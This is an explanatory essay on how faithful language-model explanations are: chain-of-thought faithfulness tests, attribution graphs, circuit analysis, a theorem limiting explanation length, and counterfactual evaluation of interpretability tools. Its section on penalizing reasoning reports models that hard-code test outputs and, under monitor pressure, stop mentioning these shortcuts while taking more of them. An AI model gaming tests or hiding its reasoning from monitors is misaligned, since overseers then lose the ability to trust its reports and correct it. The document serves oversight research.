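Hint experiments are a hard and perhaps unfair test of written reasoning, because the hint gives the model an answer and leaves it little need to reason. Du and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), among others, as indicating that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. If a calculation is too long for the model to do internally, the model has to write down the intermediate results, which a reader can follow.

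*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, September 2026) tested whether the reasoning steps a model writes control its answer. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. Suppose the model had written that 2 boxes of 6 eggs make 12, and the researchers changed the 2 to a 7. The model might reach the right answer without correcting the mistake, correct the mistake, or follow it to a wrong answer. The written step controlled the result only in the last case.

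The table shows how often each of three small models followed the planted mistake.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in 29 or more subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma answered 86.5% of the school problems correctly, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the puzzles, so it relied on its written steps most on the task it found hardest. In the clearest comparison, which used the same kind of mistake throughout, Jia and Mu changed a number, and Gemma followed the mistake in 3.9% of cases on school maths but 64.5% on long arithmetic problems. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a reasoning model, resisted planted mistakes almost everywhere and fits the pattern less well.

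The puzzle figures are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24% of the puzzle cases, compared with 44% under automatic scoring. They found rates of 15% for exam questions and 0% for school maths, so the three tasks ranked in the same order.

On easy tasks, users can therefore infer little about the answer from a mistake in the reasoning, and they can't take a right answer as evidence that the reasoning was sound. Jia and Mu avoid calling such reasoning false. A model could solve a problem internally by the same steps it writes down, and its answer could then stay the same when the text is changed because it has already computed the result. Even when the answer does depend on the text, the text may be incomplete, since a postcode can still influence which steps the model writes.

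How hard a problem is depends on the model, and this study tested only models with 9 billion weights or fewer. A problem that a small model can solve only by writing out the steps may be easy for a leading model. Any current model can probably make a yes-or-no recommendation on a short loan file without writing out many steps, so the reasons it gives for that recommendation deserve less trust than the steps it writes in a long calculation.

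### Penalizing the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warn that the method misses some cases and may be fragile. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and detect when it took shortcuts in programming tasks. It also reports that this could work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. A typical shortcut is to write a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem.

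If training penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training will strengthen whichever behavior earns more reward. In the OpenAI experiments, adding the monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models as long as the training pressure was light.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them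 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts.

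Rewarding a model for explanations that users or judges find convincing carries a similar risk. A model that gives a better-sounding reason will score at least as high as one that gives its real reason. A lender that trained a model this way could end up sending letters that applicants accept more readily but that contain less information about why it refused them. The judges in the study by Du and colleagues could seldom tell from the text which steps had mattered, so they would be unable to correct this.

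Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that messy, jargon-filled reasoning is a better sign than clean, articulate reasoning, because it suggests that training has put little pressure on the text. That seems right as a warning against trusting polished reasoning, but garbled reasoning is also harder to check, and a model can leave out a hint as easily in bad prose as in good.

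Developers can instead change how the model learns without scoring its written reasoning. Jia and colleagues tried this by weakening the direct path from prompt to answer during training, for instance by blocking the answer from drawing on the prompt during weight updates. The reward still depended only on the result. Their models, which had at most 12 billion weights, became more transparent about shortcuts in their written reasoning, and in some settings they also followed wrong hints less often.

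Such methods help only if the model reasons in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers see less of Astra's reasoning in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. To explain such a model's answers, researchers would have to examine its internal calculations.

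## Tracing causes inside a language model

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing some of the calculations behind a language model's next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of intermediate steps with arrows showing how much each step contributed to the next. The graph could show what happened between the input and the output, which a heat map or a chain of thought can't.

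### How to build an attribution graph

Each layer of a language model is made up of small units called neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to reproduce the neurons' output with a much larger set of units, and penalize it for using many of them at once. These units are the internal features. Haiku's version has 30 million, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many respond to something a person can recognize, such as Texas, and researchers label them by reading passages that activate them.

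Researchers build a replacement model by replacing the original model's neurons with the internal features. For a smaller test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the remaining differences back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. The outputs then match exactly, though the replacement may still reach them by different steps.

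With attention fixed, the steps between internal features become simple sums. The arrow from internal feature s to internal feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the weight between them. The arrows into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if this passes a threshold. The bank's first loan score worked in much the same way, with each input multiplied by a weight. But these weights apply to one prompt only, because attention changes with the prompt.

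Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The researchers rescale the arrows, ignoring their signs, so that those into each node add up to 1. If A is the table of rescaled strengths, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct routes, A² covers routes of two arrows, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. They then drop the nodes and arrows with little influence on the answer. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of what the graph explained. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so a researcher sorts related ones into groups and names each group.

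Everything so far describes the replacement model. To check it against Haiku itself, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of internal features while Haiku runs and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts. This is an intervention, like typing a larger savings figure into the bank's model, but it changes values in the middle of the calculation rather than the input.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

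Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Changing the city in the prompt would not show which it did, because a model that had memorized enough of these links would also answer correctly for Oakland.

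In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" combined with "say a capital" to activate "say Austin". The researchers then intervened on these groups.

| Change inside Haiku | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

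The last result is the most convincing because the prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a memorized link to Austin should not have switched to Sacramento. The graph also had arrows directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", which shows that Haiku used such a link too. "Dallas is in Texas" is therefore a real cause of the answer but not the only one.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

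Haiku also answered correctly when asked for 36 + 59, and the graph showed several parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". Another worked out the last digit, using an internal feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

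When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the internal features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than 92, the answer that would match 6 + 6, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It gave a good description of how people add, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same internal features as before. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to do sums separately, from training that rewarded correct predictions.

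The last-digit step also appears in text that doesn't look like addition. For the journal *Polymer*, adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication. In a citation of volume 36, the same internal feature helped Haiku predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

Tracing can also reveal that a chain of thought is misleading. The experiments with planted hints showed that a hint had changed a model's answer, but not how. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where Haiku had to calculate the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer. The graph showed Haiku working backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate results that would lead to it.

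### What the graphs leave out

The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. They seldom report how often an intervention works across many prompts, but they do for poems, where Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a different planned word into the model, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

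The method's biggest gap is attention, which it copies from the original model without explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced Haiku's answer, "B", to the letter B beside the correct option, but it did not show how Haiku had recognized 1945 as correct, which is the interesting part. The method would probably have the same problem with a loan file, because much of the work in assessing one is finding the facts that matter.

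The error nodes can hide an answer's causes too. When someone asked for malware in jumbled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the jumbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. The graphs also show only active internal features, but sometimes an answer depends on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku declines to answer questions by default, and answers when features for a familiar name suppress this default. Someone asking why it made up a fact about a familiar name has to know to look for the suppressed refusal.

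The labels researchers give to internal features are another source of error. For sums, the researchers could check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. They found that they had mislabelled some features when relying on text examples alone. For instance, they had taken the feature for 6 + 9 to mean "the answer ends in 5". They expect labels to be much less reliable for subjects like refusals, where no such check exists.

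Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding nothing wrong with a model using these tools would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed the problem. It seems right to read very little into a graph without a suspicious step, even though a successful intervention is good evidence that a step matters.

Reading the graphs is also slow. A trained researcher needs one to two hours to understand a typical graph, and Anthropic estimates a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. Each graph explains one token, so at an hour per graph, reading the graphs for a 2,000-token chain of thought would take about a year of full-time work.

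### Letting language models read the graphs

Reading the graphs has since become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make graphs for several open models, and other researchers have automated the grouping and labelling. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. The researchers made graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe each internal feature and sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a denser one.

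They tested it on 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step in 97 of them. Of the other three, it missed the step in two, and the pruned graph didn't contain the step in the third. Suppressing the group inside Gemma made the correct answer less likely and strengthening the group made it more likely, so the groups helped produce the answer and didn't just have plausible labels.

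Patel and colleagues produced 1,000 annotated graphs from Wikipedia sentences, which would cost around $50 at these prices. Another language model chose the 10 most promising, and the researchers found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma was given a sentence to continue about a highway that "begins to follow the North". It chose "Fork", and internal features for rivers were active although the text did not mention water. It then continued with "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

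Naming capitals is an easy test because researchers already knew which step to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, so this procedure would probably have missed how Haiku adds 36 and 59. *ADAG* (2026) also automates the descriptions, but groups neurons by their connections to the input and output. Neither method fills the gaps in the graphs.

### Different circuits for the same task

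A single graph explains one answer, but many researchers want to know how a model does a whole task. They look for a circuit, a small set of the model's parts and connections that is enough to do the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows that the circuit can change with the wording of the prompt.

Their method focuses on attention, which Anthropic's graphs leave unexplained. It works backwards from the answer to find which signals from earlier parts of the model made each attention head (a unit that copies information between tokens) attend to the tokens it did. It needs only one run of the original model and no replacement model. They applied it to unfinished sentences with two names, using 15 wordings and putting the names in either order. In one sentence, Mary and John have gone to a store and John is handing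 over a bottle, so the next word should be "Mary".

In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, an open research model, they formed more and smaller groups based on the wording. Franco and colleagues found that when a sentence given to GPT-2 began "Jack and Kelly" and the answer was "Kelly", the circuit marked Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the answer was the first name, the circuit relied on more general cues about the structure of the sentence. The same attention head then copied the name in both cases. Someone who studied only the first kind of sentence might report that GPT-2 picks the second name, which would be false for half the prompts.

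These descriptions are tentative, because a language model wrote them. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had a description that passed a statistical test. The method also doesn't trace what caused the neuron layers to send their signals, which matters for the Dallas question. Franco and colleagues traced that question in Gemma, and in their summary an attention head detects a geographic association at the word "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The summary doesn't mention Texas, although Patel and colleagues found a middle step for nearly all such questions in the same model. Both accounts could be correct if the neurons identify the state before the attention head moves the result. But users would get different reasons for the answer depending on which account they saw.

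Circuits can also look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models copying a sequence of tokens. Circuits found with rare tokens were larger than those found with common ones and used different connections. Yet the connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of token gave a different circuit each time, so part of the variation came from the search procedure.

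Franco and colleagues have better evidence of a real difference, because they compared the signals as well as the connections. A stronger test would be to run each of GPT-2's two circuits on the other kind of sentence, as Makou and colleagues did with theirs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests that the problem is common. It reports that circuits made of individual neurons differ between tasks, as they should, but also between examples of the same task.

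### When several explanations fit

Even for a fixed set of prompts, there may be no single right circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a network small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit in it. The network had learned to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs was on. Several circuits reproduced this behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations.

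*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in GPT-2. The researchers found one circuit for the task with the two names, then searched for another while penalizing any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. With the rest of the model switched off, each circuit gave the right name 100% of the time. When the researchers removed one circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. By the usual tests, each circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary, and a researcher who found either one could have reported it as the way GPT-2 does the task.

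GPT-2 normally runs with all its parts switched on, so a circuit that works alone may not be what produces the answer in ordinary use. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, kept the rest of the model running and changed only a few neurons. He started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". He wanted to know how many neurons such a change requires.

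Yavuz picked groups of 12 neurons in three small models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions had two steps, like the riddle, and he set the neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the models prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. The full group was rarely necessary. For the riddle, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more sure. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more sure after seeing some of the results.

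Setting neurons to zero can show that a model needs them, but not that they store particular facts. When Yavuz set another 12 neurons to zero, a model's preference for the right capital city fell by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. Yavuz therefore found no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city. Replacing "Texas" with "California" is a better kind of test because researchers can predict the specific new answer it should produce.

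If changing four neurons turns the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", those neurons still affect the answer, even if changing other neurons could do the same. But this does not show that only those four neurons caused the answer. A company that explained a refusal by pointing to one circuit could therefore choose among several true explanations, as it can with counterfactual explanations.

### Why a complete explanation can't be short

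Better tools may remove many of these limits, but Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that one will remain. They show that four conditions can't all hold together:

- the AI works in a complex environment
- it performs well
- people can understand the explanation
- the explanation is completely faithful

Proving this requires a measurable version of each condition. Let x be a prompt, y the right answer, and Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives this answer. Perplexity, 1 / Q(y | x), measures performance and is lower for better models. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and the base-2 logarithm of this is 3 bits.

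The complexity of the environment is the average Kolmogorov complexity of the right answers. The complexity of one answer y is C(y | x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces y from x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

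A completely faithful explanation is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the model's probability for every possible answer, to any precision. Because understanding is hard to define, Suzuki and Wang measure the explanation's length instead. A short text can still be baffling, but nobody can understand one that is too long to read. A text that is long only because it repeats itself can be shortened.

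Their inequality, for every model, prompt and answer, is

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed for a character (7 for plain English text), and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. The same holds on average over all prompts and answers:

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

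The model's error plus the length of the explanation must be at least as large as the complexity of the right answers, apart from small terms. So if the answers are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

The reason comes from data compression. Anyone who has the complete explanation can calculate how likely each answer is and give likelier answers shorter codes. The right answer then needs a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that reproduces the answer, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

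Suppose the right answer to a prompt has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a complete explanation of how the model responds to this prompt needs at least 1,140 characters, which is only a paragraph or two. For a single prompt, the minimum length set by the inequality is never much more than the length of the answer, so it is close to zero for a one-word answer such as "refused".

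The inequality is stricter when one explanation has to cover many cases. A bank could treat 100,000 loan files as one long prompt and their outcomes as one long answer. If the outcomes follow a complicated pattern and the model predicts them well, any complete statement of the model's rule must be long.

Complexity from pure chance doesn't have this effect. A thousand coin flips have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible prediction also has a log perplexity of 1,000 bits, and "each flip is fair" fully explains that prediction. An explanation has to be long only if the pattern is complicated and the model has learned it. This may be why readable models do so well on tables of loans or patients, where the predictable part of the outcome often seems to follow fairly simple curves.

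Language is probably different. Suzuki and Wang point out that nobody could generate good text by computer before large language models, which suggests that no short program can do it. They present this as a hypothesis because there is little hope of calculating the complexity in practice. If they are right, looking inside the model does not avoid the problem, because the internal values can count as part of the output, and the same proof then applies to explanations of those values.

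The theorem covers only texts that determine all of the model's probabilities, so partial explanations can still be useful. For example, replacing "Texas" with "California" changes Haiku's answer to "Sacramento". That statement is short, true and informative, though it determines hardly any of the probabilities. A simpler stand-in for the model can be explained completely, but it will perform worse. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They also want rules for AI to be based on the assumption that explanations are never completely faithful.

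Regulators could misread that advice. The theorem shows that an explanation must leave things out, but not that it must falsely name a factor the model ignored, so a bank couldn't use the proof to excuse a misleading letter. The theorem also doesn't establish how faithful a short explanation can be, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work.

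## Testing explanations by editing the prompt

A short explanation of a language model has to leave things out, but it can still help people predict what the model will do. Suppose someone blames a chatbot's mistake on a misleading word in the prompt. If they are right, replacing that word should usually prevent the mistake, and anyone can test this by running the edited prompt. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets someone predict what a system would do on a changed input.

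*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turns this into a measurement. Let x be the original prompt, y the model's answer, x′ the changed prompt and e the explanation. An observer P predicts the answer to x′ twice, first without the explanation, as P(x, y, x′), and then with it, as P(x, y, e, x′). The explanation is useful if the second prediction is right more often. Without the first prediction, an explanation could get credit for an answer the observer would have guessed anyway. The observer can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

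Good test cases are hard to find, because someone has to know what would change the answer. In the experiments with hints, researchers knew because they had planted the cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause.

### Thirty answers to every prompt

Their procedure, which they published in August 2026 under the name CHIVE, has four steps:

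1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects this behavior in a single answer.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behavior occurs now. It tries 5 to 15 different edits and writes an explanation.
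4. A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

### Why Gemma misread a simple function

One user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. It contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma put it between 2 and 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, even though it explained each step of the arithmetic correctly. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

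The agent tried other edits too:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Both renamed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The rest of the script removed | 93% |
| A comment added on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

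Each name alone caused few mistakes, but the two together caused many. This is an interaction, like the strict bank requiring both a steady income and a guarantor.

The table also shows why the agent's written explanations need checking. The agent listed as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding talk of bugs in order to be helpful, because Gemma sometimes still made the mistake when asked to look for bugs. But that request halved the error rate, so it clearly mattered. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and base their evaluations on the measured rates.

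### A show chosen for its place in the list

CHIVE can also expose a misleading chain of thought without a planted hint. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its chain of thought was the show's fame. The show was first in the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

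Someone who picked two of the 14 shows at random would also choose *Phineas and Ferb* about 4 times in 30, so its fame gave it no visible advantage when it was listed last. Fame could still help a little if being last hurts a show's chances enough to cancel the benefit. Putting an obscure show first would be a good further test.

In another case, Qwen's reasoning left out the cause of its response. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator, but Qwen wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. Qwen's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request.

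### Three tools that read a model's internals

The experiments produced a large set of edits with known results. Karvonen and colleagues used these edits to test three tools that read a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model calculates for each token.

- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled internal features.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them.
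- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English. It consists of two models trained together, one to write the description and the other to reconstruct the activation from it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does. Their objection makes testing against real behavior more important, because successful reconstruction can't replace it.

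In the test, an observer read the conversation and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted this claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were hard to recognize as false because each came from an edit the investigating agent had picked as worth testing.

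They also filtered out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not replicate. For Gemma 3 27B, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering and balancing. Three leading models acted as observers and judged the claims twice, first from the conversation alone and then with up to five uses of one tool. The table gives each observer's AUC for telling true claims from false ones.

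| What the observer had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools also didn't help when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead, or when they removed the filters. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings, but that didn't help either.

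The tools changed the observers' predictions but did not make them more accurate. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims. Its overall accuracy was about 73.5% without the tool and 71.5% with it. Opus had become more inclined to predict that an edit would make no difference, which is the correct prediction for false claims.

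### Descriptions without a "because"

To predict the effect of an edit, an observer needs to know whether the edited part of the prompt causes the odd behavior. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the observer could already see both in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues had Opus search the natural-language autoencoder's output on 479 true claims for an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behavior. Opus found one for only three claims, or 0.6%.

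Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones. Adding them to the prediction based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001.

Sometimes a plausible description pointed to the wrong cause. Gemma had to look up the goals of a Twitch streamer, but the user hadn't named a channel, so it filled in "xqc", a famous streamer's name. The name came from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc". The observer gave this explanation at first. After it saw the descriptions of Gemma's activations, which were full of famous streamers, it concluded instead that Gemma had picked a famous streamer.

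In another case, the descriptions corrected the observer's wrong guess about why Gemma had explained a piece of computer-generated code as a trick to prevent optimization. The observer thought the surrounding code had misled Gemma. The descriptions mentioned optimization but not the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma had memorized the association. Gemma did give the same explanation when shown only that piece of code.

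Better tools may not solve the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can seem to read a model's internals when it has only reconstructed the nearby text and answered from it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the autoencoder in several ways, such as by letting it read many layers at once. It got better at most tasks, but not at detecting whether a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. They suggest one possible explanation, that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done on a different prompt, but they tested only Qwen3-8B.

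### Was the test fair to the tools?

All three tools had done well in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide something. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used 20 models that each gave hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better at finding what had gone wrong in a deliberately misaligned model.

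These results are consistent with the new ones. A secret word stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for anything that doesn't belong. In the new test, the cause was usually a visible part of the prompt. The observer had to work out which part mattered, and a list of the concepts the model was representing doesn't show that.

Another objection is that the tools could only read activations, not change them, which ruled out interventions like swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas example. Karvonen and colleagues set this limit because changing a model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the observer was supposed to predict. The limit is reasonable, but it means their result does not count against methods that intervene. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026)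 replies that activation methods can still identify which internal states carry an edit's effect to the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues agree that good predictions on this test have no direct use, since anyone who can edit the prompt can see the result without a tool to predict it. They see the test as a substitute for cases where nobody can check the answer. One of the authors argues in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that the test was fair but didn't cover the cases where reading a model's internals looked most promising. A better case would be a model that avoids harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would need a realistic scenario in which the model could cause serious harm, which is very hard to write.

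This defense leaves the tools most useful where their answers are hardest to verify. Anthropic uses them in the reports it publishes with new models, for example to support a claim that a model represented its own rule-breaking as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have followed the rule had it not represented breaking it as legitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on cases people can check.

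### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behavior. The larger model had investigated its own behavior, so it wasn't learning from a stronger model's investigations.

They then tested both models on planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Half of the hints had changed the model's answer. The accuracy figures below follow from the error rates they report.

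| Model making the prediction | Hint is the user's opinion on a dispute | Hint in an exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 87% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3-8B | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 50% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 56% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3.5-397B | 65% | 80% |

The training carried over unevenly to a new kind of task. On new CHIVE cases, including some from simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, both models predicted their own behavior about as well as Opus did.

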